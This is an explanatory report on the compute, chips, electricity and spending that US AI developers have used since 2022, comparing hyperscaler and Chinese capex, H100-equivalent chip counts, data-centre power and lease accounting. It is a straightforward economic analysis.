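# How much compute, chips, electricity and data US AI developers have needed since 2022, and how China and other countries compare

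## The quantities being compared and their units

Training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models takes very large amounts of money, specialised chips, electricity and data. Since 2022 the leading US developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have needed fast-growing quantities of each, and cloud companies have built data centres to supply them. China is the main rival, and how far it trails the United States depends a good deal on which resource one compares and how one measures it. Company accounts are in dollars or yuan, chip estimates in H100-equivalents, data-centre surveys in gigawatts and training data in tokens, and converting between them requires assumptions.

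OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Large language models, the kind of system behind the chatbot, soon had hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue, and companies began to invest heavily in the hardware to improve and run them. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, increased its AI-related sales more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that produces many of the estimates in this field, and most of the counting conventions below are its own. Better models took more computation to build, and answering users required additional computation. Demand rose again in 2026 with AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. By May, renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. Meta and Google also use many of the same kinds of chip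 to run large models that choose posts and advertisements.

### From money to models

The first quantity is capital expenditure, or capex, which is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as land, buildings, servers and chips. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs roughly $38 billion on average per gigawatt (a billion watts) of IT power, the electricity capacity available to the computing equipment itself. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that, and the building, land and utility works for $12 billion. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle.

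Capex is a poor guide to how much computing hardware a company gets. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Amazon's own Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000. An Nvidia H100 sells for more than $20,000. The Trainium2 performs about two-thirds as many operations per second, so Amazon pays less than a third as much for the same rated performance. A dollar spent on chips in 2026 also buys more computation than a dollar spent in 2022.

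Most of the money goes on accelerators, also called AI chips, which are processors built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Buyers cannot always get chips when they want them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading ones, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Huawei has to use a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict what companies may sell to China.

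AI developers use chips for training runs, which produce a model from data, and for inference, which is the use of the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. They also use a good deal of computation on experiments that never become a product. The same chip can often do all of this, so a count of chips does not show how a company divides its capacity between research and customers.

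"Compute" means computing power, measured either as a total or as a rate. Totals are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the format most used in these comparisons. A thousand H100s running at that peak for thirty days would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Real training runs achieve only part of the peak, so the size of a developer's largest training run can't be calculated from its chip count alone.

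A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Developers count training data in tokens and also use them to measure and price inference. A benchmark described by Tom's Hardware, for example, reports tokens per second, per chip or per user, and dollars per million tokens. Such speeds mean little without the test conditions. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system from the benchmarking body MLCommons. With 1,536 requests running at once, the system produced nearly 49,000 tokens per second, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or about 161 for each user.

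### The H100-equivalent and its limits

A fleet may contain several generations of chips from several designers, so adding up the chips themselves gives a nearly meaningless number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e), taking as its yardstick the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The method is to divide a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so

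1,000,000 TPUv7 chips × 2.3 = 2,300,000 H100e.

A million Trainium2 chips, at two-thirds of an H100 each, come to about 670,000 H100e.

A chip's speed depends on how many binary digits, or bits, it uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed but reduces precision, so totals in 16-bit or 32-bit operations must be converted before they can be compared with 8-bit totals. Nvidia's data sheets usually list twice the speed most users can get, because Nvidia assumes calculations in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. Epoch AI halves those figures. Chips can also be miscounted, because one Nvidia GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs.

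The specifications of Chinese chips are uncertain. Published 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the version. The newer 910C has no published 8-bit speed, so You et al. assume it is about twice the 16-bit speed. On these figures, a 910B equals 0.28 to 0.40 of an H100, and a 910C a little under 0.8. This uncertainty adds some error to the US–China comparison, separate from any error in estimates of how many Ascends exist.

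H100e is also a theoretical measure of how much arithmetic a chip could do if data always arrived in time, which it often does not. To generate each new token, the processor has to fetch the model's parameters and its record of the preceding text from memory, and it may sit idle while it waits. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends checking whether memory bandwidth or computing speed limits a given job. In data to 2023, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that chips' computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years.

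Agents make FLOP/s a less adequate measure of a chip's capacity, because they carry long conversations from step to step. According to SemiAnalysis, operators have to hold that material in memory, move it between machines and send each conversation to the machine that already has the relevant part. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore proposed an index for Epoch AI that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. By Nexithon Technologies' account of the index, Nvidia's GB300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but roughly 25 times its capacity for agent work. Networking explains some of this difference, since a GB300 linked in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although the two use the same generation of silicon.

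Software and storage can matter nearly as much as the chip. Nexithon Technologies also reports a test in which WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud company, ran coding agents on one eight-GPU machine. The machine produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour when it could retrieve earlier context from shared storage as when it relied on its HBM alone. WEKA sells such storage, so the reported gain may be overstated, but the two set-ups would have been equal when measured in H100e.

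The 8-bit measure suits training fairly well, since most frontier training runs appear to use 8-bit numbers. It suits inference less well, and the error changes from year to year. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. A fleet of the newest systems may therefore be far more useful for running agents than an older fleet with the same H100e. H100e remains the most practical common unit, but a difference of 20 or 30% between two fleets should not carry much weight.

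### Four distinctions that change the totals

**Stock and yearly additions.** The stock is all the chips in service, and each year's purchases add to it. The two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity chip companies add worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. If a country with no chips adds 100 units in one year, 250 in the next and 625 in the third, its stock goes from 100 to 350 to 975. In the third year, its purchases grow 2.5-fold and its stock grows 2.8-fold. A country can also buy more than its rival in a given year and still own much less. Estimates of the stock usually don't subtract chips that owners have scrapped, but this error is small while most of the stock is only a year or two old.

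**Owning and renting.** OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, mainly the hyperscalers, which run the largest data centres (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and sometimes Oracle). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists rented chips under the cloud company. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis belonging to its competitor xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A table of owners would list those chips under SpaceX and a table of users would list them under Anthropic, so adding the two tables together would count them twice. Adding Anthropic's rent, which is a running cost, to xAI's capex on the chips would also count the same hardware twice.

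Renting also makes national totals ambiguous. "China's compute" could mean the chips that Chinese companies own, the chips located in China, or the chips that Chinese companies use, including those they rent abroad. US totals are ambiguous too, because US hyperscalers often build data centres in other countries.

The number of AI chips sold exceeds the number running because Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The final owner then has to receive the machines, install them and find power for them. CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips, said installation took it about three months in May 2025 and a matter of weeks by the end of that year. Because so much of the stock is new, even a short delay has a large effect on how many chips are running. Epoch AI estimated that vendors worldwide had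 sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e) by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to start work, or about 12 million if they take six.

**Chip power and whole-site power.** Each chip has a thermal design power, roughly the most electricity it can draw for a sustained period. For a current accelerator this is around 1,000 watts. Epoch AI works out what the rest of the site adds at full load, using Nvidia's GB200 systems as the model:

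- The server around the chip, with its ordinary processors and internal links, multiplies the draw by 1.53, to 1,530 watts.
- Switches and management machines outside the server multiply it by another 1.14. The result, about 1,740 watts, is the IT power.
- Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4, to about 2,440 watts. This is the facility power.

The last multiplier is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power at full load. Hyperscalers' sites tend to be more efficient, and Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for them, which would give about 2,090 watts per chip. This is the basis for the rule of thumb that a site needs roughly twice the power rating of its chips. A site with one gigawatt of facility power can hold about 410,000 to 480,000 such chips, whereas dividing a gigawatt by 1,000 watts would give a million. Similarly, the cost of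 $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power becomes about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

Power is different from energy, which electricity statistics report in terawatt-hours. A site drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, but most sites use less than their capacity allows.

### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it measures | Usual unit | What it tends to miss |
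|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Capex and revenue | Dollars, yuan | The share of spending that goes to AI |
| Chip sales estimates | Chips delivered | Chips, H100e | When the chips start running, and for whom |
| Trade records | Chips and servers crossing borders | Value, quantity | Smuggled goods |
| Satellite images and permits | Capacity of individual data centres | Gigawatts | Small sites, and who rents them |
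| Electricity statistics | Energy that data centres consume | Terawatt-hours | AI's share of the total |
| Developers' disclosures | Capacity a developer uses | Gigawatts, dollars | Developers that publish nothing |
| Model papers | Size of a training run and its data | FLOP, tokens | Experiments and inference |
| Government budgets | Public money planned or spent | National currency | Private investment |

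## What company accounts show about spending in the United States and China

Listed companies must report their capital spending, and auditors check the yearly totals, so these figures are more reliable than most others on AI. According to the asset manager Vanguard, the large US cloud companies spent $159 billion in 2022 and $416 billion in 2025, and the consensus forecast for 2026 was $777 billion. Spending dipped in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, so all of the growth came after that year. Vanguard calls the companies hyperscalers without naming them, but the totals are consistent with the combined spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

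| Capex, $ billion | Large US companies | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 159 | – | – |
| 2023 | 154 | 32.3 | – |
| 2024 | 241 | 52.5 | 77.7 |
| 2025 | 416 | 91.4 | 128.3 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 777 | 195–205 | about 220 |

The two right-hand columns are based on the companies' own reports. Alphabet's audited accounts list its purchases of property and equipment directly. For 2025, Amazon (2026) reported $139.5 billion of cash from its operations and $11.2 billion left after capex, so its capex was the difference, $128.3 billion. Between 2023 and 2025, Alphabet's capex grew 2.8-fold and the whole group's grew 2.7-fold, which is some evidence that the longer series is reliable.

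Other totals for 2025 are somewhat higher. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026), a note for the research firm CreditSights, forecasts about $750 billion for the top five companies in 2026, a 67% rise, which implies about $450 billion for 2025. That is about $30 billion more than Vanguard's figure, probably because the two count leases differently.

Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. In 2022 the same companies already spent $159 billion on warehouses, offices, ordinary cloud computing and some AI hardware. If they would have kept spending at that rate without the AI boom, the boom accounts for about $620 billion of the 2026 forecast. This crude estimate is probably a little high, because their other businesses would have grown anyway.

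### Spending in 2026 and plans for 2027

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion and Meta $34.9 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) put Microsoft's spending at $45.2 billion. The combined total for the quarter was also 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024.

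The four companies told investors they expected to spend a total of $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January forecasts. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. By the end of September the four had spent about $515 billion. To reach their targets, Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in the last quarter and Meta $49–59 billion, and some of that could easily slip into 2027. Microsoft had already cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in handing over capacity.

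Forecasts of US spending have mostly been too low. In November 2025, Chalfin and Pugh (2025) forecast in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* that the top five companies would spend $602 billion in 2026. Three months later they raised this to $750 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's also counts a sixth company, CoreWeave. In January 2026 it thought the six were on track to invest $500 billion in data centres (Insurance Journal, 2026). By December it estimated their 2026 capex at $800 billion, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026).

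The companies have only hinted at their spending for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives an expected $300 billion for Alphabet, but the company had not committed to a number. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four companies together, and Moody's expects more than that for its six. The highest projection is in S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). Moody's also expects shortages of chips and electricity to make building slower and more expensive in 2027, so part of any increase may reflect higher prices rather than more hardware.

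### What capex includes and leaves out

Alphabet gives the clearest breakdown. Most of its $51.4 billion in third-quarter capex went on what it calls technical infrastructure. About 65% of that was servers and networking equipment, which last around six years, and 35% was data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If all of the capex had gone on technical infrastructure, Alphabet would have spent about $33 billion on the equipment and $18 billion on the data centres. The split is close to the one in Epoch AI's cost estimate for a typical AI data centre. In July, Alphabet described a 60/40 split, as S&P Global (2026) reported, but it counted networking equipment with data centres at the time, so the two splits don't show a shift towards servers.

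Amazon's capital spending is harder to interpret. Its $220 billion for 2026 also pays for robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. AWS, the company's cloud division, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald counts for the third quarter. Some of the AWS money goes to ordinary servers and storage.

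Leases complicate capex comparisons more than any other item. A finance lease is much like buying on credit: the company takes on most of the cost of an asset, and some analysts add this to capex. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent and isn't included in capex. Fitzgerald's figure of $78.7 billion for Amazon includes finance leases, whereas 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion for the same quarter. Late deliveries from outside suppliers reduced Microsoft's capex, which suggests that its figure includes some leased capacity. If a supplier such as CoreWeave also reports buying the servers, a total for all six companies could count them twice.

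More often, leasing makes capex understate spending. Meta owns 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which Fitzgerald says will cost $41 billion, and it will rent the sites once they open in 2028 and 2029. Moody's describes the terms of one such venture in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Meta has committed to about $12.3 billion of rent over four years, with options to stay for up to 20. If it leaves early, it may have to compensate the owners for any fall in the property's value below an agreed level, which starts at about $28 billion. Meta judged in its 2025 accounts that this payment was not probable, so it recorded no liability for it. Moody's adds that tenants usually buy the chips for a leased building themselves, so chips will make up a larger share of a company's reported capex if it leases more of its sites.

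Capex also excludes rent for computing capacity. S&P Global noted in July that Alphabet was supplementing its own data centres with more expensive capacity from other cloud companies because it could not build fast enough. Chips that Alphabet makes for sale are excluded too, because accountants treat them as inventory. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion nine months later (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), and the company attributed a build-up of inventory to sales of complete TPU systems.

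Differences in timing matter less but can mislead. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its first quarter is the third quarter of the calendar year. Alibaba's year ends in March. Cash payments also lag behind deliveries. At the end of 2025, Alphabet still owed $15.1 billion for property and equipment it had already received, twice as much as two years before.

*China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2*, from NextFin News, reports that memory became much more expensive during 2026 and that Nvidia will raise its prices by more than 15% on systems it delivers from early 2027. Capex in 2026 or 2027 may therefore grow faster than the amount of hardware it buys.

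### Commitments and cash flow

By the middle of 2026 the five largest US companies had promised to spend another $2.8 trillion, by Moody's count. These commitments came on top of about $770 billion of debt, and Moody's left most of them out of its debt calculation. They included $1 trillion for data-centre leases that had not yet begun, up from $231 billion at the end of 2024 and $662 billion at the end of 2025.

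Alphabet's commitments came to $1.08 trillion at the end of September 2026, with $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases and other obligations. They cover energy and inventory as well as data centres, and some extend beyond 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), so such commitments are not a forecast of capex. Still, the companies would find it much harder to cut their spending in 2028 than they would have in 2024, because they have already signed so many contracts.

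Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have less and less cash left after capital spending. Their combined free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, by Fitzgerald's calculation, and in the last quarter only Microsoft's was positive. Amazon's operations brought in 29% more cash than a year earlier. But its capex grew by $94.8 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), and its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

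Capital spending reduces profit more slowly than it reduces cash. A company that spends $6 billion on servers with a six-year life deducts about $1 billion from its profit each year. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation. This is partly why its operating income rose 30% while its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. A European fine and a growing stock of TPUs also reduced free cash flow that quarter, so it looks worse than the underlying trend.

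The companies have filled the gap by borrowing and selling shares. Five of them raised $163 billion of net debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion from investors in June. S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest companies to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027.

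This does not mean the companies are about to run out of money. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year and AWS's grew by 39%, some of it from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the companies funded the early growth in spending largely with cash they already had, and further growth depends more on what lenders and shareholders will accept.

### Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance

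Four companies account for most of the private spending in China, and three of them publish accounts. In the first half of 2024 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about $7 billion on AI infrastructure, twice as much as a year before, according to GZERO Media's *China spends big on AI*. In the second quarter of 2026 alone they reported capex of 132 billion yuan, or nearly $20 billion:

| April–June 2026 | Capex, billion yuan | Growth over a year |
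|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 67.7 | 75% |
| Tencent | 52.8 | 176% |
| Baidu | 11.4 | about 200% |

This was roughly double the 64.7 billion yuan they had spent in the first quarter. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee) takes the first-quarter figure from a Chinese supplier's report. Rhodium Group, a US research firm, gives 208 billion yuan for the half-year, about 6% more than the sum of the two quarters. Part of the difference comes from Tencent, which reported 52.8 billion yuan of capex for the second quarter but paid out about 59 billion in cash.

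Rhodium also found about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in Tencent's operating cash flow for the quarter, which are not included in its capex. NextFin News treats the prepayments as part of the 59 billion yuan, but Rhodium's version seems more likely because it worked from Tencent's disclosures. If so, Tencent paid nearly twice as much for AI in that quarter as its capex suggests.

Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) over three years. The Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2026) reports that Alibaba's capex rose from 86 billion yuan in the financial year to March 2025 to 126 billion in the next. In the five quarters from April 2025 to June 2026, Alibaba spent 194 billion yuan. If the three years began in April 2025, it had spent half the planned amount in five of the twelve quarters, and at the pace of the last of those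 five it would finish about a year early.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, may be the largest spender of all. It is a private company, so outsiders have to rely on estimates and on what unnamed people tell journalists. Its capex in 2024 was an estimated 80 billion yuan, nearly as much as that of the other three combined, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. Reports of its plan for 2026 have differed a great deal:

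- In December 2025 the Financial Times reported a preliminary plan of 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion), up from about 150 billion in 2025. Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025) adds that 85 billion of this was for AI processors, and that ByteDance might spend far more if it could get more advanced chips.
- On 27 May 2026, a date given by AESOP Academy (2026), Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was considering up to $70 billion. That is about 470 billion yuan, nearly three times the December plan.
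- In August, NextFin News was still giving the plan as 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion.

The highest figure is the most the company was considering spending, and it would mean roughly tripling its capex in a year. A reasonable range for 2026 is therefore $30–70 billion, which is very wide for one company when the country's total may be around $140 billion.

Chinese companies have the same cash problem as American ones, on a smaller scale. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's net profit fell by 75% in the second quarter, and it then raised $10.2 billion by selling shares. Rhodium found that Chinese AI companies depend on shares and bank loans and have hardly used bonds, which have become a major source of money in the United States. Smaller Chinese developers have even less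 to spend. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

### Estimates of the gap

Moody's compared spending in the two countries in *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* (2026). It expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Moody's expects the six US companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027. Caixin Global combines the 2026 and 2027 forecasts for China into a range of $140–165 billion, which can be misread as a range for a single year.

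Capital Group, an investment manager cited by Lee, puts US capex at $425 billion in 2025 and $791 billion in 2026, and Chinese capex at $57 billion and $118 billion. In the earlier *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025), Goldman Sachs forecast that the top Chinese internet companies would invest more than $70 billion in 2026, or 15–20% of what US hyperscalers would spend. Rhodium calculates the same percentage from much larger spending figures.

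| Forecast for 2026 | Date | China | United States | US total as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | November 2025 | over $70bn | $350–470bn (implied) | 5–6.7 |
| Capital Group, in Lee | 2026 | $118bn | $791bn | 6.7 |
| Moody's, in Crowdfund Insider | August 2026 | $140bn | over $785bn | 5.6 |
| Rhodium Group | September 2026 | $139bn | about $800bn | 5.8 |

Estimates of China's spending as a share of US spending agree better than estimates of the amounts. Goldman's $70 billion for China was about half of what Moody's and Rhodium later expected, and the US total implied by its percentage was also far too low. CreditSights was already forecasting $602 billion for five US companies that same month, and $70 billion is about 12% of that. Goldman's percentage still looks about right only because both totals turned out much larger than it expected.

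Rhodium and Moody's reach nearly the same Chinese total, but they may not be counting the same companies. Rhodium surveyed 13, including Huawei, the three state telecoms operators, four independent data-centre companies and two AI developers. ByteDance is not on its list, although Rhodium names ByteDance's larger spending plan as the biggest contributor to growth in 2026. Moody's describes its group as leading technology companies. Including the telecoms operators raises the total. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites a forecast of 490 billion yuan for 2025 that counts them, while Moody's figure for that year is $65 billion, or about 440 billion yuan.

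The Chinese total depends even more on ByteDance. If Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu keep up their second-quarter pace, they will spend about $70 billion in 2026. That leaves $70 billion of Moody's total for the other companies, which is the top of ByteDance's reported range. Moody's therefore appears to have assumed that ByteDance will spend the maximum. If ByteDance spends $30 billion instead, the Chinese total falls to about $100 billion and the US companies outspend the Chinese ones by nearly eight to one.

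Earlier forecasts also suggest some caution about the Chinese figures. Goldman expected Chinese cloud companies to raise their capex by about 65% in 2025, and the forecast in China Banking News implied growth of 58%. Rhodium puts the actual growth at 33%. These figures cover different groups of companies, but a chip shortage was part of the reason growth was lower. Tencent's capex declined during 2025 because it had difficulty getting chips. For 2026 Rhodium expects growth of 103%. The first half of the year went better than expected, and Rhodium thinks Nvidia's H200 chips, which began arriving in August, will help the second half. It also warns that new tensions with the United States could cut off the supply.

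A fair central estimate for 2026 is therefore that US spending will be about six times China's, though anything from five to eight times is quite possible. The ratio is probably a little smaller than in 2025, when Capital Group's figures give 7.5 to one. BOFIT cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that US data-centre investment in 2025 was about ten times China's, which is well above the others. Even so, the gap in dollars is growing very fast, from $368 billion in 2025 to $673 billion in 2026 on Capital Group's figures.

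The gap in private AI investment is far wider. Stanford University's AI Index, which Lee cites, puts this investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, or 23 to one. The figures mostly cover money that investors put into companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and leave out what Amazon or Alibaba spend from their own cash. Developers pay much of what they raise to cloud companies as rent, so private investment can't simply be added to capex.

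### Cheaper buildings and dearer chips

A yuan of capex may buy more or less computing power than the equivalent in dollars, and there are reasons to adjust the comparison in either direction.

Moody's says that spending per megawatt on data-centre buildings, cooling and related equipment is significantly lower in China, and that local governments there help with land, infrastructure subsidies and tax breaks. However, the data centre itself accounts for only 35% of the cost in Alphabet's breakdown. If China could build data centres for half the US price, a facility that costs $100 million in the United States, with $65 million of equipment and $35 million of buildings, would cost $82.5 million in China. Adjusting for that difference would shrink the six-to-one spending gap to about five to one. If the buildings cost nothing in China, the gap would still be about four to one.

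When it comes to chips, however, a given sum buys more for US companies, and chips account for most of the spending in both countries. In its December plan, ByteDance allocated just over half of its capital expenditure to AI processors. US export controls keep Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best products freely, and Moody's considers the domestic alternatives inferior. US companies can also get more for their money by designing their own chips, as Amazon does with Trainium, though Alibaba has its own chips too.

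It is unclear how much more Chinese companies pay for the same performance. NextFin News cites Morgan Stanley modelling in which higher hardware costs reduce the returns on Chinese AI investment. However, the price rises the article mentions, for memory and Nvidia's systems, also affect US buyers, so they are not evidence that Chinese companies pay more. The article also claims that the same capital spending can deploy more computing power in China.

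It is possible to work out how large the premium would have to be to matter. If buildings cost half as much in China, the saving disappears once servers and networking cost about 27% more for the same performance:

| Extra cost of equivalent equipment in China | Cost of a facility priced at $100m in the US | A six-to-one gap becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $82.5m | 5.0 to one |
| 27% | $100m | 6.0 to one |
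| 50% | $115m | 6.9 to one |
| 100% | $147.5m | 8.9 to one |

A 27% premium is not very large for buyers who cannot buy the best products, so the two corrections may well cancel out, or the correction for chips may be larger than the one for buildings. Determining which is true would require much better data on Chinese prices.

A chip shortage can also reduce spending, and adjusting for price doesn't correct for that. Tencent's capex fell in 2025 when it couldn't get chips, and ByteDance's first plan for 2026 depended on how many it would be allowed to buy. Some of the gap in capex therefore exists because Chinese companies couldn't buy as many chips as they could afford. They can partly get around this by using advanced chips in other countries, and if they rent those chips, the cost may not appear in their capex.

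## How many accelerators have been sold and who owns them

Chip sales are a better guide to computing power than capital spending, because capital spending also covers land, buildings and warehouses. The most detailed public totals come from Epoch AI. By its estimate, chip companies sold at least half of the world's 20 million H100e in 2025, and five US companies owned 71% of the total at the end of that year. Chipmakers rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works out most of the numbers from revenue and prices, and the results are much more certain for some companies than for others.

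### Nvidia

Nvidia discloses more about its chip sales than any other company. It reports the revenue of its data-centre division every quarter. Most of this revenue comes from "compute", meaning chips and the servers around them, and the rest comes from networking equipment.

| Nvidia's fiscal year (ends in late January) | Data-centre revenue, $ billion | Of which compute, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
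| 2023 | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| 2024 | 47.5 | 38.9 |
| 2025 | 115.3 | 102.3 |
| 2026 | 193.7 | – |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the figures to 2025, and Rallies' *Google Launches TPU 8t, 8i Chips Targeting Nvidia's $193.7B Data Center Market* gives the one for 2026. Nvidia earned about $62 billion of the 2026 total in the last quarter, four times its data-centre revenue for the whole of fiscal 2023.

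Epoch AI uses Nvidia's compute revenue to estimate how many chips the company has sold. It subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest between chip models, mainly using what Nvidia tells investors about each quarter's sales, and divides each model's revenue by an average price. Nvidia doesn't publish its prices, so Epoch AI relies on press reports and analysts. For 2024 it assumes $25,000–32,000 for an H100 or an H200, a later version with more memory. At those prices, a billion dollars of sales could mean about 31,000 to 40,000 chips.

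Epoch AI handles this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a price, a revenue share and the other inputs at random from their plausible ranges, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI publishes the median result as its estimate and the middle 90% of results as its range. For the third quarter of 2024, it estimated 791,000 H100s and H200s, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000. Finally, it multiplies the number of each chip by that chip's rating in H100e, which is 0.15 for the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China.

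Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting sales to China. He counted the two pieces of silicon inside each Blackwell GPU separately, so his figure amounts to 3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's model, by comparison, gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

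That is a good match, although the Hopper part isn't fully independent of Nvidia's figure. When Epoch AI fixed an error in its code in January 2026, its Hopper count rose above what Nvidia had disclosed, so it raised its assumed prices slightly to lower the count, according to its *Changelog*. The Blackwell estimate is about 15%, or 460,000 chips, too low. A Blackwell in one of Nvidia's large systems is worth about 2.5 H100e, so the shortfall could be more than a million H100e. The surplus Hoppers offset some of this, leaving a net error of perhaps 4% of the world total.

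### Google, Amazon and the rest

Google designs its TPUs, and Broadcom, a US chip company, turns the designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC. Neither company discloses how many TPUs are made. Epoch AI's estimate starts from Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors, which was about $20 billion in 2025. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom AI chips, including roughly $12 billion from Google.

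For the price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of a TPU's parts and then allows for Broadcom's profit. The seventh-generation TPU costs around $5,000 to make. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the selling price as gross profit, Google pays

$5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500,

which is close to Epoch AI's median of $12,000. Two outside estimates are also about $12,000–13,000, but a third is only $8,000, and at that price the same money would buy 50% more chips.

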